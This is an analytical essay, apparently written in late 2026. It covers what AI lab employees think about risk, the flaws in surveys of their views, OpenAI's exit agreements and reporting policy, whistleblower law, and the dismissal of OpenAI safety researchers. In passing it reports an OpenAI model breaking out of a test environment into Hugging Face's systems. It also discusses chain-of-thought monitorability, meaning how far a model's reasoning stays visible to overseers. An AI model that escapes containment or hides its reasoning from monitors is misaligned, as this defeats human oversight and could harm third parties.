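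Forecasts show a similar gap. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median member expected significantly less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who were predicting human-level AI by 2026 to 2029. But the panel was deeply divided. The most optimistic quarter thought that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter thought 10%. Comparing a few chief executives with the panel's median exaggerates how neatly employment divides opinion, since many of the experts may have held views close to the executives'.

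### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie instead related people's opinions about a technology to how close they were to producing it. In his study of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, certainty didn't simply rise with closeness. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew which assumptions they had made and how little they had been able to test. Others in the missile programme, who relied on the figures without producing them, took them as settled. Doubt was high again among people further away, who distrusted the programme or preferred bombers. Plotted against distance, uncertainty starts high, dips and then rises, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

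Applied to AI, this would mean that engineers at a lab are less sure of themselves than its executives, investors and customers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the idea, because the researchers closest to the technology had such varied hopes and fears. But a group's views can vary widely even when every member is certain, as they would if half were sure that AI will be a disaster and half were sure that it won't.

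In the same survey, 5% of researchers chose "don't know" when asked about training data, compared with 25% of the British public in another poll. The people closest to AI seem more certain. This is compatible with MacKenzie's curve, which allows for doubt among distant outsiders as well as insiders. Testing the curve would require a survey that includes the people in between, such as product managers, investors and civil servants, whom these surveys of researchers leave out.

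The interviews with lab staff seem to contradict the curve, since those closest to frontier models were the most likely to see a clear path. But lab scientists occupy two places on the curve, because they produce the knowledge and also belong to an organisation committed to the technology. Their certainty also depends on the question. One lab researcher described a straightforward route to superhuman AI research but compared what lay beyond it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which nobody can see. An engineer may be confident about the next two years of progress and have no idea how it will end, and surveys that ask for a single probability can't capture both.

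### How large a sound test would have to be

Suppose that 50% of people without company ties favour binding limits on frontier AI and 40% of people with ties do. How many people would a survey need in order to find this out? The usual standard has two parts. If there is no real gap, the survey should wrongly report one no more than 5% of the time. If the gap is real, it should detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The number needed in each group is approximately

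n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, and 0.84 comes from the 80% standard. With shares of 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so a survey needs about 390 people per group. The invented survey at the start, with 200 people split into two groups of 100, would have been much too small for a gap of this size.

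At a response rate of 10%, researchers would have to invite about 3,900 frontier-company staff to get 390 replies. Field's 14 people from industry and the seven current lab researchers who gave interviews are far too few. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is large enough to compare sectors, since 23% of its sample, or roughly 980 people, worked in industry or the public sector, but it has no separate group for frontier labs.

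Sorting respondents only into industry and academia makes an effect of company ties harder to detect. Abdalla and Abdalla found that about half of the computer science professors whose funding they could determine had received company money. Suppose any company tie, whether a grant or a salary, lowers support for limits from 50% to 40%, and half of all academics have one. Support will then be 45% in academia and 40% in industry. That gap is half the size of the real effect, and a survey would need about 1,530 people in each group to detect it. If instead only working at a frontier lab has this effect, and one in five industry respondents works at one, support will be 50% in academia and 48% in industry. Detecting that gap would take about 9,800 people in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" between industry and academia is therefore weak evidence that ties don't matter.

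More replies also can't correct for who chooses to reply. Suppose lab staff are evenly split on binding limits, but supporters are nervous about answering, so only 8% of them reply, compared with 12% of opponents. Of every 1,000 people invited, 40 supporters and 60 opponents answer, and support looks like 40%. If academics are also evenly split, but both sides reply at the same rate, the survey will show a 10-point gap that doesn't exist. A bigger sample would only make the false result look more reliable. An anonymous survey with a high response rate from a known list of staff would be better evidence than one with thousands of volunteers.

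### Executives and their companies' business models

Executives have far more money at stake than survey respondents, and they state their positions in public. Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed a slowdown in September 2026, but Zuckerberg and Huang did not join them.

| Executive | Main business | Slowdown, September 2026 | Earlier view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Access to Anthropic's models | Called for it | Discussing the risk of destruction in 2013 |
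| Altman | Access to OpenAI's models | Agreed | "Probably the greatest threat" to humanity, 2015 |
| Musk | Rockets, satellites and AI models | Agreed | Potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, 2014 |
| Zuckerberg | Advertising on Meta's platforms | Did not join | Fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid, 2016 |
| Huang | Nvidia's chips | Did not join | Compared AI to a microwave oven, 2023 |

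All five men have enormous financial ties to the industry, so having a tie does not predict which side they took. Their companies' business models predict it better. The two whose companies mainly sell access to frontier models wanted to slow down, which might suit them because an industry-wide limit could preserve their lead. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if labs trained fewer models. Meta has been trying to catch up, and a slowdown might leave it behind. But Musk agreed with Amodei even though xAI was also trying to catch up.

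All five executives' positions in 2026 match what they had said years earlier. The three who had described AI as a grave threat by 2015 supported a slowdown in 2026, and the two who had made light of the danger didn't. This favours the view that their convictions came before their company ties, although Zuckerberg already had a large company to protect when he first dismissed fears about AI.

Five executives are also a very small sample. A trait that three of the five share has a one in 10 chance of matching the three supporters of a slowdown by luck. Someone who tries seven unrelated traits of this kind has a better than even chance of finding at least one perfect match. Anyone who knows how the executives split can invent a commercial motive for each of them, so the business-model explanation needs testing on new disputes before we can put much confidence in it.

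AI executives may also risk little by calling for a slowdown. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert suggests that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. An executive who expects the negotiations to fail can support them without risking revenue. These calls would be more informative if they included a specific limit that the executive's own company would have to obey.

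Business model should matter most in the dispute over open weights, because releasing a model's weights means giving away what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Meta earns its money from advertising and can afford to give models away. Nvidia gains whenever more people run their own models, whoever made them. It is therefore unsurprising that Zuckerberg has praised broad access, or that Anthropic responded separately to a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models. But Zuckerberg has also hinted that Meta may keep its most powerful future models closed, and those are the ones it would lose most by giving away. This is better evidence that business model matters, because it is a change within one company rather than a difference between two.

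A company's business model is a poor predictor of its position on regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, to many of the same customers. Yet Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded the anti-regulation fund Leading the Future, while Anthropic leads the effort to match the fund's spending. Brockman's position doesn't fit the theory that leading labs want costly rules to keep out start-ups, since that would put him on Anthropic's side. His co-founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, fit the theory better because they invest in start-ups that such rules could hurt.

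Campaign donations are better evidence of a position than speeches, because they cost money and can make enemies in government. They also show that a person's employer may reveal little about their views. Brockman was funding opponents of regulation while Altman, who runs the same company, was agreeing that AI might need to slow down.

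## Contracts, company policies and laws on what staff may say

Surveys and public statements show what lab staff think only if the staff are free to say it. Contracts can forbid them to criticise the company or disclose information. Company policies give them ways to raise a concern, and the law sometimes overrides contracts and policies.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A confidentiality agreement forbids people from revealing particular information, such as unpublished test results, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it relies only on public facts. A former employee who writes that a lab released a model too early, citing only newspaper reports, breaks a non-disparagement agreement but not a confidentiality agreement.

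Labs have good reason to want confidentiality, since a competitor could copy their methods and a criminal could exploit a weakness they haven't fixed. They have a much weaker case for non-disparagement clauses, which suppress opinions without protecting any secrets.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. People who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Vox later explained that equity often makes up most of what OpenAI's staff expect to earn, and that they tend to assume vested shares are theirs for good.

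Sam Altman replied the day after the first report, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but it makes not knowing harder to excuse.

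OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances and to release former staff from one-directional non-disparagement agreements, which bind only the employee. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Bloomberg's confirmation of this but notes that OpenAI had not clearly said it would release everyone. Anyone still under an agreement would have been unable to say so. Another post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release, out of the hundreds it said the agreements had silenced. Its title refers to a practice of some internet companies, which state on their websites that no government has secretly forced them to hand over customers' data, and delete the statement if one does. Former staff could likewise announce that they were free to criticise OpenAI, which would make the silence of the others more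 informative.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to government whistleblower payments. This is a more serious charge than suppressing criticism in the press, because federal law restricts a company's power to keep its staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained a letter about the complaint, wrote to Altman on 1 August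 that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

OpenAI may not have been the only lab to use such terms. One critic, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money for a similar promise, though without threatening to take away vested equity.

### What Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. His shares had already vested, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out, so OpenAI was offering him nothing new in return for his silence.

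The threat to take back equity may have influenced departing staff even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never carried it out. They had to accept or refuse the company's terms without knowing whether it would. Someone with $2 million in shares who saw only a one in 10 chance of losing them would have faced an expected cost of $200,000 for refusing. Few people would pay that much to keep the right to criticise a former employer, especially if they had nothing particular to say at the time.

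OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. His refusal didn't free him to publish OpenAI's secrets, because its confidentiality agreements also bind former staff.

Because of the agreements, public silence from people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is very weak evidence that they were content with the company, even though they no longer had a salary to lose by speaking. This matters for anyone who uses former staff as evidence of what people inside a lab think.

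### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI made its whistleblowing policy public in October 2024, before any other frontier AI company had done so. It replaced that policy with a much longer version on 12 January 2026. The new Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct, which means breaches of the law or company policy and dangers in the workplace. They can also report an "AI safety concern", which is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no rule has been broken. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch, weak precautions against misuse, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities.

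OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team or use a reporting line that accepts anonymous messages. The compliance team consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. The team can also conclude that the right people have already made the decision, which would end the matter. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

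Staff may also go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. This permission doesn't cover outside researchers or the press. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, so if an employee gave confidential test results to a journalist, the company would expect colleagues who knew to report it. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it says remains forbidden unless the law protects the disclosure.

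AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. AIWI is a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, and one of its leaders, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article on Kokotajlo's equity. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and judged that the new one at least partly met eight of them.

AIWI's most important remaining criticism is that the promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. A company policy doesn't create a legal right unless the company makes it binding. This policy also has no appeal for people who disagree with the outcome. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites OpenAI's latest dismissals as evidence of the risks of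 self-policing.

AIWI warns that reporting internally may be dangerous, citing research that found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers go to their employer first, they will account for about 95% of the cases even if reporting internally is no riskier than going to a regulator. AIWI also cites a better reason for caution, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*. The court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only the company about a securities violation doesn't get that protection.

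### The other companies

AIWI's January assessment found that Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Such breaches cover much less than OpenAI's category of safety concerns. A researcher who thought a release was dangerous even though it met every commitment would not be reporting a breach.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by then. In a November 2025 survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that xAI and Anthropic had policies outsiders could not read. xAI had explained this in the institute's July survey by saying that its policy applied only to its employees. But people considering a job at xAI also have a reason to read it, as does anyone judging whether staff there can speak safely.

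An unpublished policy could be better than OpenAI's, although a company with a generous policy would have an obvious reason to publish it. Even staff who can read their policy may not rely on it. AIWI says on its campaign page that it has evidence many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy.

### Dangers that are not illegal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. This works badly in AI, where lawmakers have written few rules and a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any. *A Right to Warn*, an open letter signed by lab employees in 2024, made this complaint.

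Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen this coming and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them, because they would have been reporting a danger before anyone had broken a law. Federal government workers have had protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, but private employees generally have not, though New York is an exception.

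California and the EU have each dealt with part of the problem, and a bill in Congress would go further.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on dangers | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody broke the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
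| California law, on violations | All employees | Breaches of SB 53 | Government agencies, managers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former staff, contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses, breaches of federal law | Federal authorities, Congress, managers |

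### California's SB 53

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, bars developers of frontier models from punishing a "covered employee" for making a protected report, and from making or enforcing any contract or policy that prevents such a report. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop such an employee from reporting a qualifying danger to the attorney general. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

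The law's first limit is that it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as injuries caused by a loss of control or a theft of model weights. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains them and notices something alarming may not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the boundary ambiguous and says the law covers only people whose contracts come under Californian law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group covered. Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 under an older section of the labour code, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows, but that section doesn't help them if the company has complied with the law.

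The danger also has to come from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents that the leading labs have disclosed so far has caused that much harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A warning can still qualify before anyone is hurt, because the law covers risk. But an employee who had foreseen only the Hugging Face break-in would have struggled to argue that more than 50 people might be injured.

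SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and remind staff of their rights every year. AIWI found no commitment to the updates or the reminders in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may do both in practice. OpenAI goes further than the law requires by letting all its staff use the channel.

### European rules

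The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects many more people than SB 53, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. It is also the only one of these laws that sometimes protects people who go to the press or to a campaign group. OpenAI's policy sets out the conditions in an appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees:

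- The person has already reported the problem to the company or an authority, which failed to act in time.
- The person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.
- The person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

Any one of these may be enough. The report still has to concern a possible breach of EU law, so in principle the directive, like most American laws, doesn't cover dangers that break no law. In practice this gap is smaller, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and releasing a model without doing so may be illegal. A researcher who agrees that the company did everything the Act requires but still thinks the model is too dangerous has a much weaker claim to protection.

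### The bill in Congress

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific danger," the standard that government employees already have, without SB 53's requirement of a catastrophe. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these cases into private arbitration, which can keep the disputes out of public view.

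The bill is not law as of early December 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill had not passed by mid-November either, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its prospects as uncertain. If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, Grassley and his co-sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but the bill has Democratic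 support and could still pass.

Other proposals would combine whistleblower protection with limits on state laws. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft from June that would block state laws on model development for three years. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers and override some state rules on AI. The Information reported earlier that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may accept the protections as part of a national law it prefers for other reasons.

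### Acting together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, a US law from 1935, protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Two researchers who jointly ask for a safer way to raise concerns are probably protected. If their employer fires them for asking, the National Labor Relations Board can order the employer to rehire them and pay their lost wages. An employee who acts alone usually isn't protected, unless they are speaking for colleagues or trying to organise them.

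The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who set company policy. In a lab, this could leave out many of the senior people whose warnings would carry most weight. A job title isn't enough to show whether someone is excluded, since a "research lead" may direct a team or may be an experienced scientist who doesn't.

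The action also has to concern the employees' interests as employees. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that this can include political causes that affect workers generally, unless the connection is too weak. A 1953 ruling is a worse precedent for lab staff. The court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. They were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it.

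A joint letter in which staff write that "this model could endanger the public" looks a lot like those leaflets. If they instead ask the company not to punish people for reporting dangers, the letter is much closer to an ordinary complaint about working conditions. Staff who want to make both points could connect them, for example by saying they fear dismissal if they do their safety work honestly. Even then, section 7 wouldn't give them a general right to publish trade secrets.

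### A researcher who wants to tell an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco thinks the company is about to release an unsafe model. The release would be legal and would meet the company's standards. She wants to show her test results to a friend at METR, an evaluator with the expertise to tell her whether she is right.

Her confidentiality agreement almost certainly forbids her from sharing the results. OpenAI has removed its non-disparagement terms, so she can criticise the release more freely when she leaves, but that doesn't allow her to share them. Under the company's policy, she could take her concern to the compliance team, which might decide that senior people had already considered it. If she then went to METR without permission, that would be misconduct.

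SB 53 would not protect that disclosure either, because an outside evaluator isn't one of the permitted recipients. If her job is to assess catastrophic risks, and she reasonably believes that the model poses one, she can take the results to California's attorney general. If she works on something else, or fears a smaller disaster, she probably can't rely on SB 53, because the release doesn't break the law. The bill in Congress would protect her if she warned federal authorities about a smaller danger, but not if she went to METR.

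She would have a little more freedom to speak in an EU country, but only if she could connect her concern to a breach of EU law and meet one of the conditions for going public. It is also unclear whether privately telling an evaluator counts as going public. Section 7 doesn't help while she acts alone. Even if several colleagues joined her, they would be revealing confidential results about a danger to the public rather than to themselves.

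The company could solve the problem by authorising its staff to talk to METR. Otherwise, an employee can seek advice without revealing secrets. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts. She could ask whether a certain kind of model behaviour would be alarming, but couldn't show the expert the results that had alarmed her.

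## What staff say they fear, and the cases behind it

Whether a researcher speaks out depends partly on what she thinks could happen to her. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after looking into their contact with an outsider who had recently worked for METR.

Fear, punishment and silence are easy to confuse. An employee can fear dismissal even if nobody has threatened her. A dismissal is a documented event, even when the reason for it is disputed. Silence may have nothing to do with either, since people also keep quiet when they have nothing to say or think speaking up would change nothing.

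### Testimony from 2024

In March 2024 TIME reported on a study of AI risk that the American government had commissioned. Gladstone, the small company that wrote it, passed on worries that lab staff had shared privately, without naming the staff or their employers. One person described a "lax approach to safety". Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said his team had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe.

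The excerpts are decent evidence that some staff had worries they would not put their names to, but they don't show how many did, or what those staff thought would happen if they spoke openly. Gladstone also chose the excerpts, and it was arguing for strict new controls on AI.

Three months later 13 current and former lab employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn*. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, 11 of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies for four things:

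- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't take away vested pay because of such criticism.
- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Support open criticism, and let staff voice concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

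The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The number who signed anonymously is better evidence of this fear than the statement. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI and two of the seven who had left it. The only current lab employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind.

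Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but readers could not tell whether a member of the group had alarming evidence and a strict contract or only a general worry. The letter is also a poor guide to fear at OpenAI today, because the company has since changed its exit terms and its reporting policy.

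That August, Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Research may go unpublished because an employer blocks it rather than because the researcher is afraid, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

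### Testimony from September 2026

The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of several labs in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Its article, which The Irish Times republished, describes researchers discussing the dangers in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of the employees said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development, so at least some people who had not spoken publicly were raising concerns at work.

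The newspaper's clearest statement about fear came from Connor Leahy, who said people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy is the American director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, and doesn't work at a lab. It would suit his cause if many more insiders agreed with him than had said so. But other staff spoke up within days of Coxon's warning, which supports his account, because people should be less afraid of looking extreme when somebody else has just said the extreme thing.

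In videos on the website frominside.ai, participants say that labs celebrate people who build things more than people who urge caution. If that is right, a cautious researcher can lose standing without anyone threatening her. People who agree to take part in a video are probably less afraid than most, so their accounts may understate the pressure others feel.

### Surveys of lab staff

Interviews can't establish how common a fear is. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has surveyed lab staff, and Nathan Labenz gave some of the results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was serious. No respondent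 was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively.

A result of 100% is a reason to doubt the sample. If 80% of all lab staff lacked confidence in regulators, the chance that 10 people picked at random would all lack it is about 11%. For 50 people, it is about one in 70,000. The respondents were therefore either few or unusually like-minded. Labenz also helps AIWI with donations and fundraising, as he says on the programme.

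Taken at face value, these answers are mostly about ignorance and futility. Someone who doubts her own judgement and thinks the regulator wouldn't understand her has reason enough to stay quiet even if her job is safe. One episode suggests that futility is a realistic worry. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

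The evidence on fear of retaliation is thinner. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites anonymous surveys in which staff said they were afraid of it, but that could mean a tenth of them or nearly all. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University on barriers to speaking up, for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but it also means the results won't show whether staff at one lab are more afraid than staff at another.

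Even asking employees such questions can draw a legal threat. AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels. The letter was aimed at an outside group and did not punish an employee, but an employee who heard about it might hesitate to respond.

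### What different people stand to lose

"Retaliation" covers several different losses, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

An employee who is fired loses her salary and any unvested shares. OpenAI's old exit agreements document a threat to vested shares as well.

Losing influence is harder to document. A manager can leave a critic out of a meeting, or move her to a duller project, without writing anything down. Labenz, who was not on OpenAI's payroll, describes a clear case. He helped to test GPT-4 before its release, thought the testing effort was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and took his concerns to OpenAI's board. By his account, OpenAI then removed him from the programme for doing so. He had consulted friends in the AI safety community first, so the company may also have had a complaint about confidentiality.

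Some people mainly fear for their reputation. The bill in Congress might get a dismissed whistleblower her job back, but no law can make colleagues who think she is hysterical take her seriously.

Blacklisting, where other employers quietly refuse to hire a critic, would leave almost no trace, because companies don't have to explain why they didn't hire someone. The best-known critics have found work. METR, a safety non-profit, hired Joe Benton from Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner, whose dismissal is described below, started an investment fund. But neither case shows whether another frontier lab would have hired them.

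Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. The rule applies however the job ended, so staff can have this fear even if no lab has threatened anyone. It also makes the risk of dismissal much more serious for them than for colleagues with the same views and pay who don't need a visa.

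### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superhuman systems. The company accused him of leaking information, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In a podcast interview that June, he said OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo, which argued that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him over the document, it told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

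Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. Both could be partly right. If he did share confidential material, but OpenAI would have overlooked the same small breach by an employee it liked, dismissing him for it would still be retaliation. To find out, we would need to know how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar documents, which it has not published.

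### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on some of the most sensitive safety questions at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni specialised in "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well people or software can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that does more of its reasoning internally may be faster or more capable, but nobody can check that reasoning this way. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with co-authors from several labs, including Wang, that urged companies to preserve monitorability.

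All three had been outspoken before their dismissals, and Mowshowitz collected some of their posts from that time. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% and named his employer in the same sentence. Wang said the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself was hard to overstate. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

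The trouble started on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company's security team called in several people, including the three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as a suspect. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. On the phones, investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically.

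About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and the Free Press Journal report the reason each employee says the company gave.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
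| Korbak | Monitorability; technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR, and use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Alignment tests; a cross-company agreement to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
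| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it at once |

A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of the story and say it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. They ask OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. They also say that former colleagues are now afraid to do things that used to be an ordinary part of the job.

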